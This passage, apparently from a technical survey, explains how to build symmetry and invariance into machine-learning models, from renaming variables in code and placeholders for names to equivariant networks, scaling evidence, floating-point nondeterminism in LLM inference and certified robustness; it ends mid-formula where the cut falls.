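A simple canonical form numbers the variables in order of appearance. "def area(width, height): return width * height" becomes "def area(v0, v1): return v0 * v1", and so does the same function written with a and b. De Bruijn indices, a tool from mathematical logic, remove the names altogether. For example, the function λx.λy.x takes x, then y, and returns x. A variable's index is the number of λs counted outward from it, up to and including the one that introduced it, so both λx.λy.x and λa.λb.a become λλ2.

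Neither form handles other harmless changes, such as swapping two independent assignments. The programs "p = 1; q = 2; return p − q" and "q = 2; p = 1; return p − q" give the same result, but numbering turns them into "v0 = 1; v1 = 2; return v0 − v1" and "v0 = 2; v1 = 1; return v1 − v0".

A normalizer must also leave some names unchanged. *Style, Not Self* (2026), a study of whether language models can recognize which model wrote a program, normalized 3,084 short programs by removing comments and renaming local variables. It kept the names of top-level functions, which the tests call, and those of imported and built-in functions. The first version of the normalizer missed some variables and nested functions, and the next broke imports inside functions. The guarantee therefore depends on the normalizer being correct, but a normalizer like this is a short program and much easier to check than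 a neural network.

### How much do code models rely on names?

*On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (Shen, Xi and colleagues, 2026) gave models the same code with its original names, with neutral names such as var0, and with misleading names from an unrelated program. Performance generally fell as names became less informative, and the models often described the code according to the misleading names. Prompting and fine-tuning did not remove the effect. The large models in the study date from 2024, but *Evaluating Program Semantics Reasoning with Type Inference in System F* (2025), a benchmark on working out the types of functions, found a similar weakness in stronger models. After renaming, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept only about 64% and 62% of their accuracy.

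The neutral names show roughly what a model would receive after normalization. Normalizing protects the model from misleading names but also removes useful ones. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) describes a model that reads the method name binomialCoefficient and applies the formula instead of tracing the code. *CLARC* (2026) reports that all the code search models it tested did much worse without meaningful names. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because an expression like "price * 0.2" could be a tax or a discount, and the name of the result may be the only clue.

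Giving a model the program's structure can make it less sensitive to names. In *Bridging Code Graphs and Large Language Models for Better Code Understanding* (2025), random names lowered the code summarization score by 15.2% for a model fine-tuned on text alone, but by only 0.3% for one that also received a graph of the program. The second model still reads the names, so its robustness is not guaranteed.

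If the model has to return code, the system can store a table of the original names and put them back. The output is then equivariant, meaning that renaming a variable in the input renames it in the output. Without the table, the original names have to be guessed. *Neural Variable Name Repair* (2025) trains a model to suggest a name from the surrounding code, and *More Context, Mixed Results* (2026) warns that a model may guess correctly because it saw the code during training.

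### One copy of the text for each name

Another weakness of numbering variables is that a model trained on programs with ten variables has never seen the name v25. *Names Don't Matter* (Işık and Li, 2026) builds the symmetry into a transformer instead, so it can handle more names than it saw in training.

Their network processes one copy of the text for each interchangeable name. For the formula "p and not q", p's copy is "this and not other" and q's copy is "other and not this". Renaming p to r doesn't change the copies, and exchanging p and q only changes their order. The network processes every copy with the same weights and shares information between copies by averaging, so their order doesn't matter. Averaging alone would make the names indistinguishable, so at each position that holds a name, the network restores the features from that name's copy. To predict the next symbol, it takes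 each name's score from that name's copy and averages the scores of all other symbols across the copies.

Işık and Li prove that renaming the symbols in their model's input renames them in the same way in its output. They report better results than GPT-5.2 on generating sequences of events that satisfy a logical formula. Their model's computation grows with the number of names, whereas replacing the names with numbers requires only one run on one text.

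### Placeholders for people

The same method works on ordinary text. A program can replace the names in a job application with "Person 1" and "Person 2", run the model once, and put the names back into the reply. Two applications that differ only in whether the name is "Emily" or "James" then get the same reply apart from the name, which averaging over "he" and "she" could not ensure.

Placeholders also avoid the problem with "her", which corresponds to both "his" and "him". Canonicalization needs no inverse, so one placeholder can replace all gendered pronouns, and "She lost her keys" and "He lost his keys" become identical. But "Anna told Ben that she was late" becomes "Person 1 told Person 2 that [pronoun] was late", which no longer shows who was late. Numbering the pronouns would preserve this, but it requires first identifying whom each pronoun refers to.

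Restoring the text is also harder than restoring variable names. If the reply contains the pronoun placeholder, the program has to use the grammar of the sentence to choose between "she" and "her". In languages where adjectives agree with a person's gender, it may have to change other words too. The model can't use anything that depends on who the person is, such as Marie Curie's achievements or the effect of a patient's sex on a diagnosis.

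The guarantee covers only the names that the program finds. If its list contains "James" but not "Ayaan", one applicant gets a placeholder and the other doesn't, so an incomplete list can itself cause unequal treatment.

### Which equivalences have a computable canonical form?

Renaming is one of many changes that preserve a program's behavior. *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* (2026) used 13 groups of such changes to test models that detect programs with the same function. On one collection, rewriting constants alone lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100) of CodeBERT, an older code model, by 24.66 points.

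No normalizer can remove all such differences. Blass and Gurevich (1984), in *Equivalence Relations, Invariants, and Normal Forms*, point out that an equivalence relation on strings has a computable canonical form exactly when a program can decide whether any two strings are equivalent. The proof has two directions:

1. Suppose a program computes a canonical form c. To decide whether x ~ y, compare c(x) with c(y). If x ~ y, they are equal by definition. If they are equal, then x ~ c(x) = c(y) ~ y.
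2. Suppose a program can decide equivalence. The search from the previous section, which returns the first equivalent text in a fixed list, then computes a canonical form. If the list runs from the shortest string to the longest, the search ends at x at the latest, since x ~ x.

Program equivalence is undecidable. For any program P, let A be a program that runs P, discards its output and then prints 0, and let B be a program that only prints 0. A and B behave the same exactly when P eventually stops. We could therefore use a test for equivalence to determine whether any given program stops, which no program can do in general.

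A network that gives the same yes-or-no answer to any two programs that behave the same must give every program the same answer, even if it never computes a canonical form. Running the network decides a property of a program's behavior, and Rice's theorem says that an algorithm can decide such a property only if all programs have it or none do. The theorem concerns programs of unlimited length. A table could in principle cover the finitely many programs that fit into a model's context, but no general method can compute such a table for every context length.

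Even decidable relations can be impractical to check. A program can test whether two logical formulas are equivalent by trying every combination of true and false, but 20 variables have over a million combinations, and no known method is fast for all formulas.

Fortnow and Grochow (2009), in *Complexity Classes of Equivalence Problems Revisited*, show that a canonical form can be hard to compute even when equivalence is easy to check. Call two numbers equivalent if their squares leave the same remainder when divided by 15. The squares of 2, 7, 8 and 13 all leave remainder 4, so a canonical form has to map these numbers to a single one, say 2. If we start with 7 and get 2 back, the difference is 5, a factor of 15. If we start with 8, the difference is 6, which shares the factor 3 with 15. A fast canonical form would let us find factors of numbers with hundreds of digits in the same way, and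 nobody knows a fast method for that on ordinary computers. But the remainder is easy to compute and identifies the class. A network can take it as input because the invariance proof doesn't require the representative to belong to the class.

### Using a language model as the normalizer

A designer could also ask a language model to rewrite every prompt in a standard form. This can handle changes in wording that no fixed rule covers, but it guarantees nothing, because nothing in the model's design ensures that equivalent prompts get the same rewrite. In the earlier experiment with Gemini models, asking for a standard form made one model's answers more consistent and the other's less so.

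The typo corrector that Jones and colleagues tested had the same weakness. It is a neural network that tries to restore the intended word, and when it guesses wrong, BERT receives the wrong word. Finding the worst case would require running the corrector on every possible misspelling, whereas with the encodings one only has to list the possible codes.

Checking the rewrites helps only partly. For code, a program can number the variables in the original and the rewrite and confirm that the results match, which proves that only names have changed. But "def area(a, b): return a * b" and "def area(x, y): return x * y" are both correct rewrites of the earlier function. If the language model produces the first for one user and the second for another, both pass the check, but the main model still receives two different inputs.

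## What accuracy does built-in invariance cost?

Making Gemma 2B ignore the order of answer options raised its average accuracy, while averaging GPT-2 over gendered words made it slightly worse at predicting text. The effect of built-in symmetry depends largely on whether the correct answer is the same for every member of an orbit and whether all members are equally common in the data.

If the correct answer is the same throughout each orbit and all forms of an input are equally likely, averaging cannot raise the expected loss with a convex loss function. If the correct answer differs within an orbit, every invariant model makes some errors. If the answer is the same but the data come mostly in one form, invariance may help or hurt.

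### Why averaging cannot hurt on symmetric data

A loss function is convex if the loss of an average prediction is never higher than the average loss of the separate predictions. Squared error is convex. So is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. Let y(x) be the correct answer for x, and let f̄(x) be the mean of f(gx) over all g in the group. If y is invariant, then

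loss(f̄(x), y(x)) ≤ mean over g of loss(f(gx), y(x)) = mean over g of loss(f(gx), y(gx)).

If the loss is convex in the prediction, then by Jensen's inequality the loss of the averaged model f̄ at x is at most the average of f's losses at the transformed inputs gx. If the data distribution is also invariant, gx has the same distribution as x, so each of those losses has the same expected value as the loss of f at x. The expected loss of f̄ is therefore at most that of f, for any f.

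For squared error, averaging reduces the mean error over the orbit by exactly the variance of the predictions over the orbit. The function 2a + b from the first section gives 7 on (3,1) and 5 on (1,3). If the correct answer for both is 6.5, the squared errors are 0.25 and 2.25, with a mean of 1.25. The averaged prediction, 6, has a squared error of 0.25. The difference, 1, is the variance of 7 and 5.

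Accuracy is not convex, so averaging can lower it. Suppose a yes-no question has three equally common versions, and a model gives the correct answer probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.1 on them. The model is right on two of the three. The average probability is 0.4, so the averaged model is wrong on all three, although its log loss falls from 1.17 to 0.92.

Averaging can also fail when the output is a direction. *Robot World Models Are Not Invariant to How the Actions Are Written* (Karim and Chlon, 2026) gives an example in which the correct direction is (1, 0) and the model predicts (1, 0), (−0.9, 0.44) and (−0.9, −0.44) on three versions of an input. The mean points along (−1, 0), which is further from the correct direction than any of the three predictions.

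### When the correct answer changes within an orbit

An invariant classifier gives every input in an orbit the same label, so it is wrong on every input whose correct label is different. Its error on an orbit is smallest when it chooses the label with the most probability mass, and that minimum is the orbit's total mass minus the mass of the chosen label. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) prove in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* that the sum (or integral) of these minimum errors over all orbits is a lower bound on the error of any invariant classifier. A classifier that can represent every invariant function can reach this bound.

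For example, the word lists of Basu and colleagues pair "king" with "queen". Suppose 8% of the questions to a chess program are "Can the queen cross the whole board in one move?", where the correct answer is yes, and 2% are the same question about the king, where it is no. The orbit has mass 0.10 and its most common label has mass 0.08, so the error floor is 0.02. The best invariant classifier answers yes to both and gets the king question wrong.

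Averaging a perfect model's outputs may not achieve this minimum error. The original model outputs yes for the queen and no for the king, so the average gives each answer a probability of 0.5. If the program breaks the tie in favor of no, the error is 0.08. Plain averaging weights both versions equally, regardless of how often each occurs. A model that is invariant during training can learn that yes is correct four times as often as no.

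For numerical outputs, the invariant prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the mean of the correct answers, weighted by how common each version is, and the remaining error is their weighted variance. If the correct outputs in the chess example were 10 and 0 instead of yes and no, the best shared output would be 8, and the orbit would add 0.08 × 2² + 0.02 × 8² = 1.6 to the expected squared error.

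Real tasks often mix symmetric and asymmetric cases. Invariance to half turns makes a digit classifier confuse 6 and 9, but it is correct for a 0, which looks the same upside down. An upside-down 4 is not a digit, so the constraint only makes the classifier treat a 4 like an input that never occurs in the data. Wang and colleagues call this extrinsic equivariance. It does not raise the lowest achievable error, but they prove that it can still harm a model.

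Invariance also reduces accuracy when some versions of an input contain less information than others, even if they all have the same correct answer. Karim and Chlon prove that an invariant predictor's log loss can't be lower than the best log loss achievable from the least informative version alone. They had considered making a robot's prediction model invariant to which of two cameras recorded a scene. The model ranked the true outcome 6.6th among the candidates on average with one camera and 23.3rd with the other. Requiring the same prediction from both would have lost the better camera's advantage, so they rejected the idea.

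### When the data come mostly in one form

Suppose the correct answer is a + b plus random noise, which is invariant to swapping a and b, but in the data a typically varies by about 10 and b by only about 1. A linear model w₁a + w₂b can learn w₁ precisely, but its error in w₂ is about ten times larger because b hardly varies. The error in w₂ has little effect on predictions because it is multiplied by b, which is small.

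Averaging over the swap replaces both weights with their mean, so half of the error in w₂ now multiplies the large number a. This happens because the average includes the model's output on (b, a), an input unlike those in its training data.

Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025), in *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, derive the expected errors for normally distributed inputs. With 103 training examples and noise of variance 1, their formulas give an expected squared error of 0.020 for the ordinary model, 0.255 for the same model averaged after training, and 0.0099 for a model that has a single weight from the start. The symmetry is correct in each case, but in this example it reduces the error only when it is imposed before training.

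Imposing invariance during training doesn't always help either. Lawrence and colleagues prove that when a model has more features than training examples, training on all transformed copies of the data can give a larger error than training on the original data. This can happen if features that change under the group are strongly correlated with features that don't. The changing features can then substitute for the invariant ones, but training on transformed copies makes them useless.

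A dataset's asymmetry can be measured by training a classifier to distinguish original examples from randomly transformed ones. If all transformed versions are equally common in the data, the classifier can only guess, and its accuracy is 50%. When images are rotated by a random multiple of 90 degrees, the highest possible accuracy is 87.5%, because one rotation in four leaves the image as it was. The classifier reached 86.9% on the handwritten digits in MNIST, so almost all of them are upright. On the molecules in QM9 it reached 98.3%, apparently because the software that generated them placed them in standard orientations.

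The table shows how several ways of handling rotations performed on the original, unrotated test data.

| Method | Digits, accuracy | 3D shapes, accuracy | Dipole moments of molecules, error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 98.8% | 78.1% | 100 |
| Same network, trained on rotated copies | 97.6% | 62.0% | 52 |
| Group averaging | 98.0% | 61.9% | 43 |
| Equivariant layers | 98.0% | 60.1% | 41 |

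The errors are in thousandths of an atomic unit. For the 3D data, the group-averaged model used a random sample of rotations.

On 3D shapes, invariance lowered accuracy by 16 to 18 points. The orientation of a shape is informative because the dataset's designers aligned the objects in each category. A network that received only an estimate of the orientation classified 12.5% of the shapes correctly, compared with 8.9% after random rotation. The ordinary network can use this information, but relying on it lowered its accuracy to 16.9% on randomly oriented shapes, compared with 62.4% for the network trained on rotated copies.

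The molecules also come in standard orientations, yet equivariant layers more than halved the error. The orientations carried almost no information about the dipole moment, which describes how charge is distributed in a molecule. When Lawrence and colleagues turned every molecule so that its dipole moment pointed along one axis, the ordinary network beat the equivariant one.

They also suggest that small parts of molecules matter. When they cut the molecules in QM9 into fragments, their classifier distinguished original from rotated fragments with only 65.9% accuracy. The same chemical group therefore occurs in many orientations even when whole molecules don't, and a network that treats all orientations alike can learn from each occurrence. They have not established that this causes the gain.

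Similar conventions occur in text. Lawrence and colleagues examined a language model's training data, which lists the atoms in crystals. The order of the atoms has no physical meaning, but the researchers who built the dataset had found that shuffling them made the model worse at generating crystals. A classifier distinguished the original lists from shuffled ones with 95% accuracy, so the lists follow a convention that the model can use.

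*The Geometry of Invariant Learning* (Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand, 2026) describes the same trade-off for data augmentation, which means training on transformed copies of the data. The paper proves a bound on the gap between training and test loss that depends on how far the transformations can move an input. Large transformations make the model depend less on individual training examples, but they also move the training data further from the test data. The bound therefore favors moderate transformations, such as small rotations.

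### How many examples can symmetry save?

If the symmetry is correct, an invariant model has less to learn. Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, gave the first proof, for linear models, that invariance strictly lowers the expected error. Earlier work had only lowered upper bounds on the error, which doesn't show that the error itself falls.

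In the linear setting of Lawrence and colleagues, with more examples than features, the expected squared error is the noise variance times d/(n − d − 1), where d is the number of free weights and n the number of examples. If a model has 20 features in ten interchangeable pairs, tying the weights in each pair reduces d from 20 to 10. With 50 examples and noise of variance 1, the error falls from 0.69 to 0.26. With 1,000 examples, it still falls by about half, but only from 0.020 to 0.010.

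Larger groups can save far more. *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021) analyzes kernel methods, which predict from the similarity between inputs. The error bound for an invariant kernel has the same form as the bound for an ordinary kernel with the number of examples multiplied by some factor. As the number of examples grows, this factor approaches the size of the group, and no method can do better under the same assumptions. For the group of 24 orderings of four options, an invariant method could thus learn from 1,000 examples what another method learns from up to 24,000. With fewer examples, the factor can be much smaller.

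Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, extend the analysis to infinite groups such as rotations, which bring an additional gain by reducing the dimension of the problem. For example, a function of a point in the plane generally depends on two coordinates, but a rotation-invariant function depends only on the distance from the origin. Like most results of this kind, both analyses rely on symmetric data.

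Karim and Chlon tested how much data can replace a symmetry. Their networks classified lists of numbers by whether they met three conditions on median, spread and range, none of which depends on order. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Length of list | Training examples | Unconstrained | Invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,000 | 85.8 | 97.9 |
| 8 | 100,000 | 96.8 | 99.5 |
| 16 | 1,000 | 75.6 | 97.4 |
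| 16 | 100,000 | 91.8 | 99.4 |
| 32 | 1,000 | 70.8 | 97.8 |
| 32 | 100,000 | 81.0 | 99.3 |

The gap shrank with more data, from 12.1 to 2.7 points for lists of eight numbers and from 27.0 to 18.3 points for lists of 32. But at every list length, the invariant model trained on 1,000 examples beat the unconstrained one trained on 100,000. This task is unusually favorable to invariance because the researchers designed its answer to be exactly invariant.

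In another experiment by Karim and Chlon, encouraging invariance helped when there was little training data but hurt slightly when there was more. A robot's commands can specify either target positions for its joints or changes from their current positions, and each form can be computed from the other if the current positions are known. They trained a network to predict the features of a future camera image from the current image and the commands, adding a penalty for disagreement between the predictions from the two forms. They then measured how highly the network ranked the true future among 384 candidates. A strong penalty improved the average rank by 6.59 places with 150 training examples but worsened it by 0.38 places with 1,200.

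The reversal is small and comes from three training runs. The method also differs from built-in invariance, because the penalty discourages disagreement but doesn't rule it out, and it competes with the main training objective.

The reversal is stronger if the symmetry is wrong. With more examples, the unconstrained model can learn how the answer varies within an orbit. The invariant model can't represent this variation, so its error can't fall below the floor, and with enough data the unconstrained model overtakes it.

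### Does scale make built-in symmetry unnecessary?

AlphaFold 2, which predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins, used equivariant layers. Its successor AlphaFold 3 dropped them and learned the symmetry from transformed training examples, as Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* Many researchers have made the same choice because ordinary transformers are simpler to build and run efficiently on existing hardware. They argue that a model with enough data and compute can learn a symmetry by itself.

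Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) tested this argument in *Does equivariance matter at scale?* by training models to predict how rigid objects move and collide. They compared an ordinary transformer with one equivariant to rotations, reflections and shifts. Neither used position encoding, so both were already equivariant to reordering of their inputs and the comparison concerned only the geometric symmetries.

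With a fixed compute budget, the equivariant transformer did much better than the ordinary one when the training set was small. Training the ordinary transformer on transformed copies of the data closed this gap, but only with thousands of passes through the data. When training used each example once, transformed copies made no difference and the equivariant transformer still did better.

The team then varied the training compute from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, with practically unlimited data. At every budget, the equivariant transformer's loss was about half that of the ordinary one. The losses fit the following curves, where C is the number of operations:

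- ordinary transformer: 1.03 / C^0.268
- equivariant transformer: 0.14 / C^0.236

The exponents are so close that the difference could be due to chance. If they were exact, the curves would meet at around 10²⁷ operations, but this is far beyond the tested range, and Brehmer and colleagues make no claims about it. They also counted operations under idealized assumptions. Two of their models with equal counts could differ tenfold in training time, and the equivariant code used the hardware less efficiently, so a developer may not get the full advantage of equivariance in practice.

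In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) found that the advantage of equivariant networks grows with scale. They trained networks on 34 million molecules to predict energies and the forces on atoms. The loss fell as a power of compute, with an exponent that depended on the architecture.

| Network | Geometric features | Exponent | Reduction in loss from ten times the compute |
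|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Raw relative positions | 0.142 | 28% |
| EGNN | Vectors | 0.173 | 33% |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles | 0.255 | 44% |
| eSEN | Higher-order features | 0.403 | 60% |

Measuring training time on identical hardware, instead of counting operations, gave a similar ranking. Training on transformed copies did not change the unconstrained network's exponent. When that network was trained repeatedly on 1% of the data, transformed copies prevented overfitting, but its gap to eSEN kept growing with compute. Penalizing symmetry violations did not change the exponent either, and it took six times as much compute per example.

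Symmetry alone can't explain these results. The three lower networks in the table all have rotation symmetry built in, yet their exponents range from 0.173 to 0.403, so the richness of their features must matter too. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh left out ordinary transformers because training them at larger sizes was unstable on this task. Their unconstrained network passes messages between neighboring atoms, so the study doesn't directly test the kind of model that replaced equivariant layers in AlphaFold 3. The study also doesn't cover frames or canonicalization.

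More recent evidence is mixed. *Symmetry-Informed Deep Learning for Electromagnetic Scattering* (2026) reports that equivariant models outperformed augmented ones even on the largest training sets. Part of the advantage arose because all models were trained for the same number of passes through the data, and equivariant models learn faster. When the researchers continued one run far longer, the loss of the augmented models seemed to approach that of the equivariant ones, but they expect that fully closing the gap would take an extremely long time.

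Santos-Escriche and colleagues found that some symmetries are much easier to learn than others. They trained a small transformer to classify 3D shapes and varied the number of transformed copies of each shape. The model learned to ignore rotations, shifts and changes of scale from a few copies. It needed many more copies for transformations that distort angles, such as stretching a shape along one axis, and was still less accurate on them.

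The transformer's design helps explain the difference. Its attention scores are computed from products between pairs of points, and rotations preserve dot products, so the network can easily learn rotation invariance. The trained networks had nearly the same attention scores for a shape and its rotated copies. An architecture can therefore favor rotation symmetry without having it built in.

The network also stayed approximately invariant to larger shifts and changes of scale than those in its training data. But learned symmetry doesn't always extend beyond the training data. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) found that large image classifiers trained on enough data can be as equivariant as networks with built-in equivariance. However, they were less equivariant on test images than on training images, and the gap grew for images unlike the training data.

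A network can also do well on average but fail badly on individual inputs. In Karim and Chlon's robot experiment, a network was trained on both forms of the commands, and its predictions for the two forms had an average cosine similarity of 0.94 (1 means the same direction). On the worst test input, the similarity was 0.78. The strongest penalty in this comparison raised the lowest similarity to 0.995. Another input could still give a lower value, because 0.995 is the minimum over their test inputs, although they describe the result as turning "usually agrees" into a guarantee.

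## What remains to be verified once invariance is built in?

Proofs of invariance treat a network as a function on real numbers, but the program that runs it also rounds, breaks ties, splits text into tokens and interprets the user's input. Each of these steps can break the invariance. Invariance also doesn't limit how the output responds to small input changes that don't come from the group.

### Three numbers whose sum depends on their order

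Many language models compute in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which the next number after 1 is 1.0078125. Suppose a program adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in that order. The first two sum to about 0.0043, and adding 1 gives about 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078125 because it is just past the halfway point. If the program instead starts with 1 and adds 0.0016, the result rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1 again.

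The numbers come from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025). With 32-bit numbers, both orders of addition give the same result in this example, but for 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 the two sums differ by about 0.000000015.

Order-invariant networks rely on floating-point sums. Deep Sets adds up the features of the elements, and attention adds up the values of the tokens. Reordering the inputs changes the order of these additions, so rounding can make the results differ slightly, and the differences can grow from layer to layer.

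Egressy and Stühmer ran into this problem with Set-LLM, their order-invariant language model. They trained it in bfloat16 but evaluated it with 32-bit numbers, which they call crucial for invariance in practice. They then saw no inconsistencies, but the running time increased by a constant factor. Higher precision reduces the rounding differences but does not remove them.

A small difference matters when two tokens are almost equally likely. In one example by Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, but on other hardware or with other settings, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Always picking the most likely token then produces a different word, which can change the rest of the reply.

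In one experiment, researchers ran four language models on the same prompts under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size (the number of requests processed together). For one small reasoning model, the standard deviation of accuracy on competition math problems across the 12 settings was 9.15 percentage points with 16-bit numbers (bfloat16) and zero with 32-bit numbers. On easy coding problems, it was 1.67 points with bfloat16 and 0.37 points with 32-bit numbers.

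### Why the same prompt can give different outputs

Rounding alone does not make a program unpredictable. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that a GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data gets the same bits every time. According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), much of the variation users see comes from batching. A server processes several requests together, and the batch size can change the order in which the GPU adds numbers. One user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server.

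Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, define inference as deterministic if the same model, deployment settings, prompt and starting state of the random sampler always produce bit-for-bit identical scores for every next token. They tested two widely used inference engines, vLLM and SGLang, which both offer a mode meant to achieve this. They varied the batch, how the engine split up the prompt, whether it processed tokens together or one at a time, and whether it reused stored results. The table shows how many of 784 comparisons matched, with the better result for each model where they tested two versions of the attention code.

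| Engine and mode | Llama3.1-8B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | 282 | 78 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | 784 | 447 |
| SGLang, default | 269 | 130 |
| SGLang, deterministic | 784 | 338 |
| Vosti | 784 | 784 |

Vosti is the team's own engine. Determinism does not imply order invariance, because two orderings of the options are two different prompts. But canonicalization needs determinism. If a program sorts the options first, both orderings become the same prompt, and a deterministic engine returns the same bits for both at any precision.

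Group averaging also needs a sum that doesn't depend on order. Whichever version of the input it starts from, the program runs the same set of transformed inputs, so a deterministic engine returns the same outputs in a different order. Sorting these outputs before adding them makes the sum independent of that order. Equivariant networks need an order-independent sum in every layer. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) mentions existing methods for this, such as accumulators that add numbers exactly and round only at the end.

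All of this assumes the hardware and software stay the same. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that major updates to the library of GPU routines changed a model's hidden features by 1% to 5%. Batch-invariant routines can also give different results on different types of GPU, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026). Two orderings of one question can therefore get different answers if a server sends them to different machines.

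### Ties, tokens, seeds and parsers

Rounding can also create ties, as it did for PINE's document scores. Near 20, bfloat16 numbers are 0.125 apart, so scores of 20.01 and 20.05 both round to 20. If a program then picks the first tied option, the answer depends on the order of the options. Breaking ties by the option's text avoids this.

Tokenization can break the symmetry before the model starts. Many tokenizers use different tokens for "ant" at the start of a line and "ant" after a space. If a prompt lists "ant, red fox, blue whale" on a new line, moving "ant" to the end changes its token. The proof for Set-LLM assumes that each option keeps its tokens, so each option should be tokenized separately. Similarly, a word-swap list that pairs "he" with "she" but omits the capitalized forms misses pronouns at the start of a sentence.

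A model whose probabilities are invariant to the order of the options can still change its answer when the options are reordered, if it samples with a fixed random seed. Suppose "heat" and "light" each have a probability of 0.5, and the program draws the random number 0.3. It adds up the probabilities in the order of the list and stops when the total exceeds 0.3, so it returns whichever option comes first. Going through the options in alphabetical order fixes this.

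A parser that misreads the prompt can make a model invariant to changes that should affect its answer. Suppose the parser splits the options at line breaks, and one option consists of the lines "Add the water" and "Add the acid". The parser treats them as two options, so the model has to give the same answer when the lines are swapped, even though the order of these steps matters when diluting an acid.

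### Aliasing in image networks

Suppose a row of pixels alternates between 1 and 0. A layer that keeps every second pixel returns only ones, but if the row shifts by one pixel, the layer returns only zeros. This is aliasing, which occurs when a grid is too coarse for the pattern it samples. If the layer first replaces each pixel with the mean of itself and its right neighbor, it returns 0.5 everywhere, before and after the shift.

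Aliasing can also make a pattern move the wrong way. A wave with five cycles, sampled at eight points, gives the same values as a wave with three cycles. When the original wave moves right, the three-cycle wave moves left. If the image also contains coarse patterns that move correctly, the samples taken after the shift are no longer a shifted copy of the samples taken before it.

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues measured such errors in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*. The Lie derivative is the rate at which a network's output changes as the image begins to shift or rotate, after undoing the same transformation on the output. It is zero for an exactly equivariant network. The chain rule splits it into one term per layer, which shows where the error arises.

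In convolutional networks, much of the error came from downsampling and from activation functions, which create finer detail than the pixel grid can represent. In image transformers, the largest share came from the first step, which cuts the image into patches. In ResNet-50, each layer's share of the error was almost the same for shifts, rotations and changes of scale, which suggests that aliasing is the main cause of the error in all three cases.

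Tests that shift images by whole pixels miss errors that appear only under fractional shifts. A convolution followed by ReLU passes such a test exactly, but it can fail for a shift of half a pixel. Blurring before downsampling reduced this error in ResNet-50, though by less than larger training sets or better training methods did.

### How to test a model over an orbit

A test for order invariance could go as follows:

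1. Choose a set of inputs that includes difficult cases, such as two options with the same text or two options with almost equal scores.
2. List the whole orbit of each input if it is small. Otherwise draw random transformations.
3. Run the model on each version, undo the transformation on the output, and compare the probabilities bit by bit. Comparing only the final answers would hide small differences that could change the answer to another question.
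4. Run the unchanged input just as often, in batches of different sizes. If these outputs differ too, at least part of the problem is nondeterminism.
5. Change something that should matter, such as the order of the words within an option. If the output never changes, the program may be discarding information.

One disagreement in step 3 proves that the program is not invariant, unless step 4 shows that the outputs vary anyway. Agreement proves invariance only for the versions tested. If 300 randomly drawn pairs all agree, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such pairs would disagree, but an attacker might still find a rare failure. vLLM's batch-invariant mode passed every comparison on Llama3.1-8B and failed many on Gemma3-4B.

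The choice of which orderings to test also matters. For questions with five options, Egressy and Stühmer tested only the first 24 of the 120 orderings. If their program listed them in the usual lexicographic order, the first option stayed in first place in all 24. Their theorem covers the other 96 for Set-LLM, but the ordinary models may have done worse on them.

If a model has been proven invariant, testing is mainly useful for finding errors in the implementation. An indexing error usually affects almost every input, so a few hundred tests would probably reveal it. Rounding changes an answer only when two scores are very close, so finding such cases takes many more tests.

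### From one certificate to a whole orbit

An invariant classifier can still change its answer because of a little noise in the input. For example, the function 1,000(a + b) is invariant to swapping a and b, but raising a by 0.01 changes the output by 10. Ruling out a change of answer requires a separate certificate of robustness, but invariance makes each certificate cover more inputs.

A classifier f has a certified radius ε at x if every input within distance ε of x gets the same label as x. Suppose f is invariant and the group preserves distances, so that d(gx, gz) = d(x, z) for all x, z and g. Then f has the same certified radius at every member of the orbit of x. The proof takes four steps:

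1. Take any member gx of the orbit and any input z within distance ε of it.
2. Applying g⁻¹ to both does not change their distance, so g⁻¹z is within ε of x.
3. The certificate at x therefore gives f(g⁻¹z) = f(x).
4. By invariance, f(z) = f(g⁻¹z) and f(x) = f(gx), so f(z) = f(gx).

The classifier that tests whether a + b > 3 is invariant to swapping a and b. It outputs yes at (3,1), and the nearest point where its output changes is about 0.71 away. Swapping preserves distances, so the same radius holds at (1,3).

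Rotations, reflections, shifts and reorderings preserve the Euclidean distance between sets of points, but scaling does not. If a classifier is invariant to halving all coordinates, a certified radius of 0.1 at x implies a certified radius of only 0.05 at x/2. Similarly, word swaps preserve the number of words in which two texts differ, but not the number of letters. "King" is one letter away from "ring" but "queen" is not, so a certificate against single-letter typos for a text containing "king" does not carry over to the same text with "queen" in its place.

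Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, extend the idea to outputs that should transform with the input. They call a prediction f(x) robust if

d_out(f(x), g⁻¹f(gx′)) ≤ δ

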